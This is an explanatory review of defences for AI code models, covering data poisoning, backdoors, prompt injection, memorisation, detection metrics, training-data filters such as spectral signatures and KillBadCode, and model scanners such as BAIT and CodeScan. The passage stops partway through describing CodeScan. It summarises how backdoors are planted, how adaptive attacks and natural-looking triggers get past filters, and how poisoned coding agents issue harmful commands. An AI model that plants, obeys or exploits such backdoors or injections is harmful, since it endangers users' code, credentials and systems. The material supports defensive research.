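# How well defences protect AI code models and the code they write

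## How code models are attacked and how a defence is measured

A code model is a language model trained to write, complete, search or analyse program code. The first widely used ones, such as the original GitHub Copilot, suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) date that generation to 2020–2022 in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*. Chat assistants followed, joined since 2024 by coding agents, which can also read files, run commands and change a project by themselves. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents.

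Each generation of code models has given attackers more to target. A completion model can at worst make a bad suggestion, which the programmer may reject, but a coding agent that goes wrong can copy a password out of a file or run a harmful program before anyone looks. Developers and researchers have proposed defences at almost every stage of a model's life, from filtering its training data to checking the code it produces. The evidence for these defences is very uneven, and interpreting it takes some knowledge of how code models are built and what the usual scores measure.

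### From collected code to finished software

Developers begin building a code model by collecting text. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen Team collected source code in 370 programming languages from GitHub, the public host of software projects, for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a code model that anyone can download. They added programming pages from the open web and many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. The code they grouped by project came to about 600 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

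Nobody can inspect that much text by hand, and anyone with an account can publish on GitHub, so very many people could interfere at this stage. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a less obvious route in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy one of the listed domains and replace its contents. The attacker wants a model that recommends flawed code to programmers. Collection also picks up sensitive material that nobody planted. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) points out that public code contains developers' names and email addresses, passwords and access keys. A model may later repeat them.

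Training then runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller set of worked examples, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for results, typically code that passes its tests. The Qwen Team built roughly 800,000 practice tasks by putting bugs into working projects. Fewer outsiders can tamper with these later stages, but some can, because developers often buy examples and ratings from contractors or train on users' reactions. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), poisoned feedback pushed a model towards an insecure way of connecting to online services. The rate at which the model chose an insecure program over a secure one rose to 53%. That is close to chance, so the feedback had removed a preference for the secure version without creating a strong preference for the insecure one.

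Many companies download a model instead of training their own. An attacker who uploads a doctored model has had full control over its contents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that harmful behaviour planted this way can go undetected in the usual functional tests, and NIST cites research in which it persisted after the user fine-tuned the model.

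A model working as a coding agent reads bug reports, documentation, web pages and the output of other programs. Maloyan and Namiot rank possible attackers by what they can do. The weakest can only place text where an agent will read it, such as in a bug report. A stronger one publishes a tool or extension that agents use, and the strongest can also tamper with network traffic. The attackers' aims include stealing source code and credentials, inserting flaws into a project, gaining wider access, disrupting work and leaving a way back in. A model's user can also be an attacker, by asking questions meant to extract private training data.

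The last stage is the finished software, whose users may never have heard of the model. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) adds two concerns. An agent may write harmful code and run it almost immediately, which leaves no time for review. Software also depends on packages written by other people, and a minor update can make any of them malicious, even if earlier versions were safe.

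### Three families of attack, and insecure code without an attacker

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in the data a model is trained on. If the resulting behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model has a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a harmless backdoor. Their models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. In a second version, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The team tested each model with and without the trigger. They also tested the German version with phrases that resembled the trigger, and these mostly had no effect. A developer who does not know the trigger could therefore test such a model at length and see nothing odd.

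In the same experiment, Souly and colleagues trained 72 general language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number needed may differ for other models and attacks, because these were not code models and gibberish is easy to teach. The result still undermines the idea that a bigger dataset dilutes the poison.

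Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Suppose someone publishes thousands of small programs that always name the loop counter "teapot", and a model trained on them starts using that name in everybody's code. The attack becomes serious if the programs share a subtle flaw instead of an odd name. This kind of attack is easier to notice than a backdoor because it shows in ordinary use, but it is harder to distinguish from a flaw the model learned from data that nobody poisoned.

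In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attack doesn't change the model's training. A harmless example would be a project description with a hidden request that AI readers add a short poem to their summaries. NIST traces the weakness to the design of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. Prompt injection becomes dangerous when the model is an agent, because an agent can act on what it reads.

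Attackers can extract memorised data by asking a model ordinary questions. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce pieces of its training data word for word, which can include somebody's access key or private code. Researchers study it safely with "canaries", invented strings that they put into the training data and later try to get back out. If the model completes the string, it has memorised it. Text that occurs many times in the data is much more likely to come back, so *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* recommends removing duplicates.

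Code models also write insecure code when nobody attacks them. They learn by imitating public projects, which are full of flaws, so the same survey describes the typical result as code that works but is unsafe. Rewarding a model for passing tests does not fix this, because a program can pass every test of its function and still let an intruder in. A filter that removed every planted example would therefore leave the ordinary flaws in place. Studies also need to report how often a model wrote flawed code before the attack. If the rate is 30% before poisoning and 35% after, the attack accounts for 5 percentage points, and a study that reports only the 35% makes the attack look seven times as strong as it is.

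### What the scores count

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Researchers measure it with and without the defence, because a low rate may owe little to the defence. For example, an attack that succeeds 4% of the time against a defended model may succeed only 5% of the time without the defence.

Detectors and filters sort items, so they need further measures. A detector might, for example, examine 1,000 files, of which 20 contain hidden instructions, and flag 18 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 harmless files.

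- Recall, the share of harmful items caught, is 18 ÷ 20, or 90%.
- The miss rate, the share of harmful items let through, is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. It always equals one minus recall.
- The false positive rate, the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, is 49 ÷ 980, or 5%.

Even with a false positive rate of 5%, 49 of the detector's 67 alarms are false, nearly three in four, because harmless files are so much more common than harmful ones. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, warn that frequent false alarms block legitimate work, require needless human inspection and eventually lead people to abandon the detector. They also criticise studies that report only the "area under the curve", a summary of how well a detector ranks harmful items above harmless ones. A detector in use needs a cutoff in that ranking, and some detectors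 with high summary scores had high miss rates or false positive rates once the cutoff was set.

Recall does not directly measure safety either. A missed injection may still fail because the model ignores it. Whether poisoning succeeds may depend on how many bad examples remain after filtering. If an attacker plants 250 documents, a filter with 90% recall leaves 25, well below the 100 that failed in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. If the attacker plants 2,500, the same filter leaves 250.

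Testers should score usefulness separately, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero and a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. For defences that alter the model or its instructions, Jia and colleagues ask for absolute results on tasks with known answers. For a code model, that could be the share of programming problems it solves. Many studies instead report how often the defended model beats a reference model, but the two can do equally well on that comparison because both are poor. NIST says testers should measure protection and usefulness together, on the same version of the system, because improving one often worsens the other.

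### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, researchers prepare the attacks in advance and run the same list against every system. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and a defence that fails one is weak, but passing is much weaker evidence of strength. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that a real attacker sees an attempt fail, tries something else, and can learn from the responses what the defence blocks and what it misses. An adaptive test includes such an attacker, which may be a person or a program. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model wrote injections, observed the results and revised them over hundreds of rounds.

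The two kinds of test can give very different results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports attacks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The best attack in the existing public test succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model on one set of tasks and measured them on another, and the success rate rose to 81%. The model was the same in both measurements. Both figures are far out of date as a description of current models.

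Retraining a model on known attacks has the same problem. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a model trained on a narrow set of handmade attacks may not resist new ones, even in the same situation.

Even an adaptive test can prove only that a defence has a weakness, not that it has none, because an attacker with more skill, time or computing power might succeed where the tester failed. A low attack success rate therefore deserves more trust when the study reports how hard its attackers tried.

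### Why a low rate can still be a high risk

Most published attack success rates are for a single attempt, but attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%. Where an attacker can try again just by posting another comment, a defence that cuts the success rate tenfold may only delay a successful attack.

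Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, and CAISI's data show how it can fail. Its staff tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% over 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, success within 25 tries would have been practically certain. Instead, some tasks worked most of the time and others rarely. In an extreme case, an average of 1% could mean that one task in a hundred always succeeds and the other 99 never do. Repetition would then add nothing, but an attacker who can choose the task could pick the one that always succeeds. Results for each task over several attempts are more informative than one average.

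Attackers can realistically make large numbers of attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, in scenarios that included coding agents. They found at least one successful attack on every model.

### Grades of evidence

The studies behind these defences fall into four grades, according to what they can establish. One is the controlled experiment, which changes one thing and holds the rest as steady as possible. Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents and repeated each training run three times with different random starting points, so they could attribute the backdoor to the poison. Such an experiment cannot measure how often anyone poisons training data outside a laboratory.

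A benchmark is a shared set of tasks used to score different systems. AgentDojo, which CAISI extended for its tests, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a chat platform and a bank. Benchmark scores are comparable only if the systems were tested under the same conditions. NIST says that results from different papers routinely cannot be compared because their assumptions and methods differ. A benchmark, like a controlled experiment, is weaker if it uses a fixed list of attacks.

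Researchers can observe real use through incident records, logs and studies of working developers. These sources capture pressures that no simulation includes, but they miss attacks that nobody noticed. Teams that adopt a defence may also have been more careful from the start, so if they have fewer incidents, the defence may not be the reason.

Untested expert advice comes last. NIST, for example, suggests that designers assume prompt injection will sometimes succeed and divide work among several models with different permissions. The reasoning is sound and the advice may well be right, but without a test we don't know how often attacks would succeed or how much useful work would be lost by dividing it this way.

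## Filtering poisoned examples out of training data

Developers can try to stop data poisoning before training by choosing sources carefully and filtering out suspicious examples. Researchers have tested filtering far more than source selection. A company that downloads a finished model never sees the training data, so it has to scan the model instead.

### Choosing sources

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, advise developers to prefer trusted sources, give less weight to anonymous web text and screen the rest. For code, the obvious sign that a project can be trusted is its popularity, but *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that an attacker can inflate a malicious project's popularity to get it past a cutoff.

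Trusted sites also supply little of the text. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in a modern pretraining collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). Most of the rest comes from general crawls of the web. The same study introduced a way to measure whether planted text survives crawling, text extraction and the usual quality filters. Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that such text can get through. Quality filters remove spam and broken pages, so a well-written poisoned page can pass them. A developer who discovers the poison only after pretraining may have to train the model again from scratch.

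Manual review cannot replace a filter, even when the dataset is small enough to read. *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people identified only 4.45% of the poisoned code.

### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Researchers developed the spectral signatures filter for image recognition in 2018 and later adapted it to code. It relies on traces that poisoning leaves inside a model. If a trigger determines the model's answer, the model's internal representations of the triggered examples should have something in common. The procedure has five steps.

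1. Train a model on the suspect dataset and record its representation R(x) of each example x. This is a vector, or list of numbers. CodeBERT, a small code model from 2020, produces 768 numbers per example.
2. Compute the average representation R̄ and subtract it from each vector, which leaves each example's difference from the average.
3. Find the direction v, a vector of length one, along which these differences vary most.
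4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction: score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose each example has two numbers instead of 768, and v is (0.6, 0.8). A clean example that differs from the average by (1, −0.5) has a projection of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and a score of 0.04. A poisoned example that differs by (3, 4) has a projection of 5 and a score of 25. Squaring the projection makes a large difference count equally in either direction along v.

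Ordinary code also varies a lot, so the poison may not lie along the single main direction. Versions of this method for code therefore usually add up the squared projections onto the k strongest directions.

Activation clustering compresses the same kind of internal vectors to a few dimensions, then uses a standard clustering algorithm to divide the examples into two groups. If one group is smaller than a set threshold, the filter treats its examples as poisoned. This works only if poisoning is the largest difference between the examples, but groups of clean examples can easily differ more in length or purpose.

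Le and colleagues tested spectral signatures on code summarisation, in which a model describes a function in a sentence. The attack made the model give the same reassuring description to every function containing a trigger. The trigger was a fixed piece of code that never runs, randomly generated code that never runs, or variable names adapted to each function. The team poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the examples with each type of trigger, giving nine scenarios. They ran 28 versions of the filter on each scenario, 252 combinations in all, varying k (from 1 to 50), the model that supplied the vectors (CodeBERT or the similar CodeT5) and the share of the dataset removed (10% or 15%). Without a filter, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

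Earlier studies had mostly set k to 10 and removed 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had planted. Le and colleagues report that these settings were inferior in six of nine scenarios (66.67%). In their table, the best settings give a lower attack success rate than the usual ones in only five scenarios, because both bring it to 0% in the other four. Each cell below gives the attack success rate with the usual settings, then with the best ones.

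| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0% → 0% | 98.25% → 28.07% | 100% → 42.11% |
| Random code | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4.29% | 100% → 99.02% |
| Adapted names | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 38.95% → 13.68% |

The drop from 100% to 4.29% shows how misleading a filter's results can be when its settings are poorly chosen. But Le and colleagues found the best settings by measuring how well each one worked, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. The best k depended on the amount of poison. At 1%, values of 15 or more usually stopped the attack and values below 10 mostly failed, while at 5% and 10% small values did better.

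The filter therefore works best for someone who already knows roughly how much poison there is. Le and colleagues suggest that a suspiciously high test score can be a clue. If the test data comes from the same poisoned source, a heavily poisoned model scores well on it because the planted answers are so easy to predict. In their experiment, the quality score for summaries rose from 17.5 to about 25.6 at 10% poisoning, but only to 18.0 at 1%, too small a rise to notice. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that uses patterns in the data to decide how much to remove, without knowing the poisoning rate. It suppressed a range of attacks in tests on 19 attack configurations, but it works on pairs of images and captions, so the result may not carry over to code.

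Filtering also removes many clean examples. A filter that discards 10% of a dataset in which 1% is poisoned throws away at least nine clean examples for each poisoned one. Which clean examples it loses depends partly on style. When Le and colleagues inspected the filter's mistakes on adapted names, they found that it missed longer and more complex functions when it used CodeBERT's vectors, and shorter and simpler ones when it used CodeT5's. The scores evidently reflect ordinary properties of code as well as the poison.

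### Why high recall did not mean protection

Testing 28 versions of a filter properly means training a new model after each one. To avoid this, researchers often choose settings by recall, which needs only one training run. Le and colleagues checked how well recall predicted the protection they later measured, using a rank correlation, where 1 means that the two measures rank the settings in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation across all settings was 0.311. Recall predicted protection well at 1% poisoning, with a correlation of 0.863, but at 5% and 10% the correlation was practically zero.

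One likely reason is that the attack's success depends on how much poison remains after filtering. If 10% of the training data is poisoned, a filter with 90% recall still leaves about 1% poisoned, which was enough for a 100% attack success rate in these experiments. Raising recall from 20% to 90% could therefore leave the success rate at 100%.

Attacks with different triggers also need different amounts of poisoned data to succeed. In the 5% scenarios, the filter caught about 97% of the fixed-code examples and the attack still succeeded 28% of the time, while the attack with adapted names never succeeded, even though the filter caught only about 94% of its examples. These catch rates are calculated from the figures Le and colleagues report for how clean the dataset was after the best 15% removal. Filtering the training data may not explain all of the protection, because the team also ran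 the filter on the test inputs and counted an attack as successful only if the triggered input got past it.

Le and colleagues recommend replacing recall with another quick measure, the share of kept examples that are clean, which had a correlation of 0.761 with protection. Some of its advantage over recall is easy to explain, since 90% recall leaves a much cleaner dataset when 1% of the examples were poisoned than when 10% were. But the measure also did better among scenarios with the same poisoning rate, which is harder to explain. In the 5% group, its correlation with protection was 0.569, compared with −0.045 for recall. If the poisoning rate and the number of removals are fixed, higher recall always means a cleaner remainder, so the two measures should rank the settings almost identically. Until someone explains that gap, retraining the model and attacking it is the only convincing test.

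### Filtering by how natural the code looks

A newer kind of filter examines the code itself and needs no model trained on the poisoned data. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one such filter, KillBadCode, based on the idea that people write code repetitive enough for a simple statistical model to predict much of it. An inserted trigger interrupts the pattern. KillBadCode first trains a 4-gram model on a small set of trusted code. This model predicts each token from the three before it, using counts of which tokens followed each three-token sequence in the trusted code.

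Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Writing H(s) for the logarithm of the perplexity of a snippet s, KillBadCode deletes each token t in turn and computes the drop

d(t, s) = H(s) − H(s without t).

A positive value means the snippet looks more natural without the token. The filter adds up each token's positive values across the dataset, treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as suspected triggers, and discards every example that contains one.

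The totals matter because many harmless tokens are also surprising. Suppose an attacker has put the variable name "teapot" into 1,000 snippets, and deleting it lowers H by 0.5 each time. Deleting a legitimate technical name might lower H by 0.9, but the name might appear in only five snippets. The technical name looks more suspicious in a single snippet, but its total over the whole dataset is 4.5, compared with 500 for "teapot". When Sun and colleagues tried ONION, a filter for ordinary text that checks each snippet separately, it wrongly flagged between 34% and 86% of the clean examples.

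In a test on one poisoned dataset, the simple 4-gram model outperformed larger language models. It reached 100% recall with a false positive rate of 3.81%. With CodeBERT, recall fell to 59.87% and the false positive rate rose to 65.24%. With the much larger CodeLlama, the false positive rate was 92.87%. Sun and colleagues explain that the larger models use the wider context and so recover quickly from one strange token, while the 4-gram model uses only the three preceding tokens and does not.

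KillBadCode was tested in 20 scenarios, which combined five ways of poisoning with four tasks: finding defects, finding duplicated functions, searching for code and repairing it. In each scenario, 1% of the training examples were poisoned. Average recall was 100%. The paper reports an average false positive rate of 8.30%, but the 20 rates in its results table average about 6.8%.

Even so, most removals would be mistakes if only 1% of the examples were poisoned. Out of 100,000 examples, the filter would remove all 1,000 poisoned ones and 8.30% of the 99,000 clean ones, or about 8,200, so only about one removal in nine would be correct. At a false positive rate of 6.8%, it would be about one in eight. The paper reports that 78% to 100% of removals were correct, but those figures fit a dataset with roughly as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

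Losing that much clean data did little harm in these tests. On defect detection, CodeBERT's accuracy was 61.65% with filtering and 61.90% without it, while filtering cut the attack success rate from 99.24% to 33.53%. A model trained on clean data scored 30.82% on the same attack measure through ordinary mistakes, so the filter had removed nearly all of the attack's effect. On code repair, however, the model trained on filtered data still produced the attacker's program 15.18% of the time in one scenario, while a clean model never did. This suggests that the filter missed some poisoned examples.

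#### Fewer false alarms

*A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension called DetBadCode, which adds two checks to discard fewer clean examples. One compares how often a suspected token t occurs under each label. In defect detection the labels are "defective" and "not defective", and an attacker who wants flawed code to pass must attach the trigger to "not defective". The check computes log(P(t | label 0) ÷ P(t | label 1)), which is zero for a token equally common under both labels and far from zero for one much more common under either label. It combines this with a second measure of imbalance and drops a token from the list of suspects unless the imbalance is statistically marked.

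The other check uses static analysis. If deleting a suspected token from a snippet would break the program or change its meaning, the token probably belongs there, so the filter keeps the example.

On the defect data, the checks cut the false positive rate from 14.88% to 2.04% for randomly generated code and from 23.43% to 14.41% for renamed variables. Recall stayed at 100%, and the run took 25 minutes instead of 20. Comparing labels produced most of the improvement. The summary of this later paper repeats the 8.30% figure, but that figure is for KillBadCode without the checks.

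Other filters did far worse in the same 20 scenarios. Spectral signatures caught an average of 26% of poisoned examples on defect detection and under 8% on each of the other tasks. Activation clustering caught between 17% and 55% on average, and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the clean examples. Le and colleagues' results suggest caution about the spectral signatures figures, since better settings might have raised them in some scenarios.

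CodeDetector, a filter designed for code, had a recall between 0% and 3.33%. It looks for single tokens that sharply reduce a model's performance when inserted, so it misses triggers made of several tokens that each have little effect alone. Sun and colleagues had to rebuild CodeDetector from its published description, and its creators had not confirmed that the copy was faithful, so the low recall is weak evidence against the original.

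#### Where naturalness filters fail

Sun and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks that chose triggers to look more natural. Average recall fell only slightly, to 96.48% and 94.93%. They did not report how often these attacks succeeded, and in Le and colleagues' tests, similar recall did not always stop the attack. Yuan and colleagues added a test with triggers that a language model wrote to suit their surroundings. The filter caught 94.22% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 23.52% of the clean ones. The same table lists an attack success rate of 97.66% for CodeBERT trained on this dataset. It is unclear whether this was measured before or after filtering; if after, the filter did almost nothing to stop the attack.

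The filter also depends on its trusted code being clean. About 2,000 snippets are enough, and they can come from a different source than the data under inspection. But when Yuan and colleagues poisoned just 0.5% of the trusted set, equivalent to ten snippets in a set of 2,000, recall fell from 100% to 0.11% because the 4-gram model had learned the trigger as normal code. Source vetting therefore still matters, although 2,000 snippets are much easier to vet than a web crawl. Recall also fell to 8.37% when the team changed only how the program divided code into tokens.

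Both papers limit the filter to triggers in the code itself, not in comments. Yuan and colleagues expect it to have difficulty detecting backdoors triggered by a coding style, where no particular token is out of place. Poisoning without a trigger is probably even harder to detect, because a common security flaw looks natural. This kind of filter also cannot remove the trigger-like behaviour that some models learn from data nobody has tampered with.

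Filters have also missed poisoned examples in training data other than code. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on examples submitted for fine-tuning. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which were well written and on topic.

### The poison that a filter leaves behind

The few poisoned examples that a filter misses can still do harm, even in a huge dataset. The best test of this is an October 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

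They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, which depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. This is a problem for any measure based on shares, including the one Le and colleagues recommend, because a large enough dataset can be 99.999% clean after filtering and still contain enough poisoned examples for the attack to work.

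The study's main backdoor only made the model write gibberish, not produce insecure code, steal anything or run commands. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as backdooring code, which earlier work had found harder to plant.

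An attack can also need fewer than 250 poisoned examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 fine-tuning examples (2%) produced an attack success rate above 90%. Preference training on clean data then switched the backdoor off, but a developer could hardly count on that in advance.

Hu and colleagues addressed two of the gaps left by the 2025 study. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained them as coding agents using only clean data. The backdoor, which made the agent issue a harmful command, survived this training. Each model had 32 attempts per prompt, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt issued the command. For the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that users' own requests might contain,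 and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker had to place in the agent's input. The attack succeeded more often on larger models. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and their ordinary abilities matched those of clean models.

One part of this experiment in effect simulates a very good filter. Using the rare string and the largest model, Hu and colleagues cut the poison from 0.1% of the data to 0.0005%, about 2,500 documents, as a filter with 99.5% recall would. The attack success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, so even imperfect filtering can help a great deal. But some attacks still succeeded, and the result comes from a single training run, in which an intermediate amount of poison gave an even lower rate of 0.8%. They did not repeat the reduction with the more dangerous trigger.

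A filter would need a recall of 99.95% to cut the number of planted documents from roughly 500,000, or 0.1% of that dataset, to 250. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, and they doubt that current methods can achieve it when the planted documents read like ordinary technical prose. Deduplication removes only copies, so it would miss planted documents that are each worded differently.

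### How far the tests are from current training

Nearly all the results on code filters come from small models and small datasets. Le and colleagues used only CodeBERT and CodeT5, on one task in one programming language. Sun and colleagues measured the effect of filtering mainly on CodeBERT, which has about 125 million parameters. They repeated one task with StarCoder-1B, which has about a billion, and the attack success rate again fell to the level of a clean model. Their largest training set had 251,820 examples. None of these studies tested a filter at the scale of current training, which can include hundreds of billions of tokens of code, as it did for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

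Spectral signatures and activation clustering would be awkward to use at that scale because they need a model trained on the unfiltered data. On the code repair task, training took over 24 of the nearly 25 hours each method needed. For a large model, this could mean pretraining twice, unless a small model could find the poisoned examples instead.

KillBadCode needs much less computing time, and processed the largest dataset in 43 minutes. If those functions averaged about 100 tokens, and if the work grows in proportion to the text, one such machine would take about two years to process 600 billion tokens, and several hundred would take about a day. A large developer could manage that. The false positives would be a bigger problem, because 8.30% of 600 billion tokens is about 50 billion tokens of mostly good code. The filter always chooses ten suspects, so it would discard examples even from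 an unpoisoned collection. DetBadCode's comparison of labels could keep some of the good examples from being discarded, but raw pretraining code has no labels.

Real poisoning might also be far rarer than 1%. If 250 documents in a collection of 10 million were poisoned, a filter with perfect recall and the same false positive rate would discard about 3,300 clean documents for each poisoned one. Measuring how losing that much code affects a model would take two full pretraining runs, one with the filter and one without. The collection that Hu and colleagues poisoned would suit this test, since they know exactly which documents they planted.

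## Scanning a finished model for poisoning

A company that adopts a code model can examine only the files it downloads or, if it rents access, the service's responses to its requests. It may also plan to fine-tune the model on its own code.

Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't make a poisoned model safe. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, a paper from the 2026 ICSE software engineering conference, tested code encoders, which are models such as CodeBERT that turn code into vectors for other tasks. The researchers planted backdoors in three encoders, then fine-tuned them on clean data for three tasks, as an unsuspecting customer would. The attack still succeeded 91.62% of the time on average, while ordinary performance fell by only 1.26%. Filtering the customer's data would not have helped, because none of it was poisoned. Encoders don't write code, so these figures may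 not apply to coding agents. However, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining also survived training on clean data.

### What signatures and file scans prove

A buyer can start with two checks that are also used for ordinary software. One is a digital signature. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the model's files and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since someone with the secret key signed them. This exposes a doctored copy on a download site, as long as the buyer knows which public key to trust and nobody has stolen the secret key.

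The other check is a malware scan. Model files can contain program code as well as numbers, and Microsoft warns that an attacker can hide malware in them that runs as soon as someone loads the model. It recommends malware scanners as a first line of defence and offers scanning for prominent models in its own catalogue.

Neither a malware scan nor a signature check can reveal poisoning that happened before the publisher signed the files. A backdoor is part of the model's learned numbers, so a malware scanner has no suspicious program to find. The signature covers whatever the training produced, so if a company unknowingly fine-tunes a poisoned base model and signs the result, its customers receive a backdoored model with a valid signature. Finding the backdoor requires testing the model itself.

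### BAIT and the attacker's answer

An unknown trigger is hard to find because it could be almost any string of words, and the searcher doesn't know what it would make the model do. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for the planted output, called the target.

The method relies on a side effect of next-token prediction. A model poisoned to produce a target phrase after a trigger also learns that each word of the target leads to the next. Suppose the target is "Teapots are best at noon", and clean answers almost never start with "Teapots". If a tester puts "Teapots" after an unrelated question, the poisoned model will tend to finish the sentence, even without the trigger.

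Shen and colleagues derived a lower limit for this effect. Let α be the probability that the model gives the whole target, m tokens long, when the trigger is present. If the target hardly ever occurs in clean data, then on an arbitrary prompt followed by the first t − 1 tokens of the target, the average probability of token t is at least roughly

α^((t + 1)/m).

With α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, the lower limit for the last token is 0.78. Real models can fall below it because the assumptions hold only approximately.

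BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the start of a sequence. It adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, extends the sequence with the most probable token and repeats. The sequence's Q-score is the average probability along its finished length. BAIT flags a model as backdoored if any sequence has a Q-score above 0.9.

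Averaging a word's probability over twenty prompts gives only a rough estimate. In one case, the correct second word averaged 0.17 and a wrong word 0.26, but with about 300 prompts the correct word's average settled at 0.68. When the choice is this uncertain, BAIT tries several candidates and looks one word further ahead. The target's next word had a probability of 0.99 after the correct word, while the most likely word after the wrong one had a probability of 0.17.

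BAIT worked very well on general language models. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models and report an average area under the curve of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five older methods. Scans in the main comparison took 13 minutes on average. In an adaptive test, an attacker had to alter 40% of the fine-tuning examples to get the model's Q-score below the cutoff, which lowered its score on ordinary tasks by about a third. The Q-score was still 0.89, compared with 0.35 for a clean model, so a slightly lower cutoff would have caught the poisoned model.

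### Why code misleads BAIT

BAIT did much worse on code models. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Jin and colleagues tested it on models they had fine-tuned to suggest insecure code. They gave BAIT the first token of the target, which a real defender would have to find, but it still recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models. It also raised false alarms on 19 of the 27 clean models (70.37%).

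BAIT's false alarms come from ordinary programming idioms. For example, a clean model may follow the word "month" with January, February and March in any program. BAIT treats the same output across unrelated prompts as evidence of a planted answer.

BAIT also misses real targets, because a poisoned code model may write the same insecure operation with a different file name or variable name each time, so the tokens differ between outputs. The theory behind BAIT fits code poorly too, because it assumes that the target's words hardly ever occur together in clean data, but insecure code often consists of common commands in a slightly wrong arrangement.

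### CodeScan

Yan and colleagues designed their own scanner, CodeScan, to compare the structure of programs instead of their exact words. It has five steps.

1. Choose the classes of security flaw to look for. The main tests used three: letting an attacker's script run in other people's browsers, skipping the check of a website's identity certificate, and accepting connections from every network the computer is on.
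2. Collect 20 clean prompts for each class. Each is the beginning of an ordinary program, cut off just before the line that matters for security. A clean model normally completes it safely.
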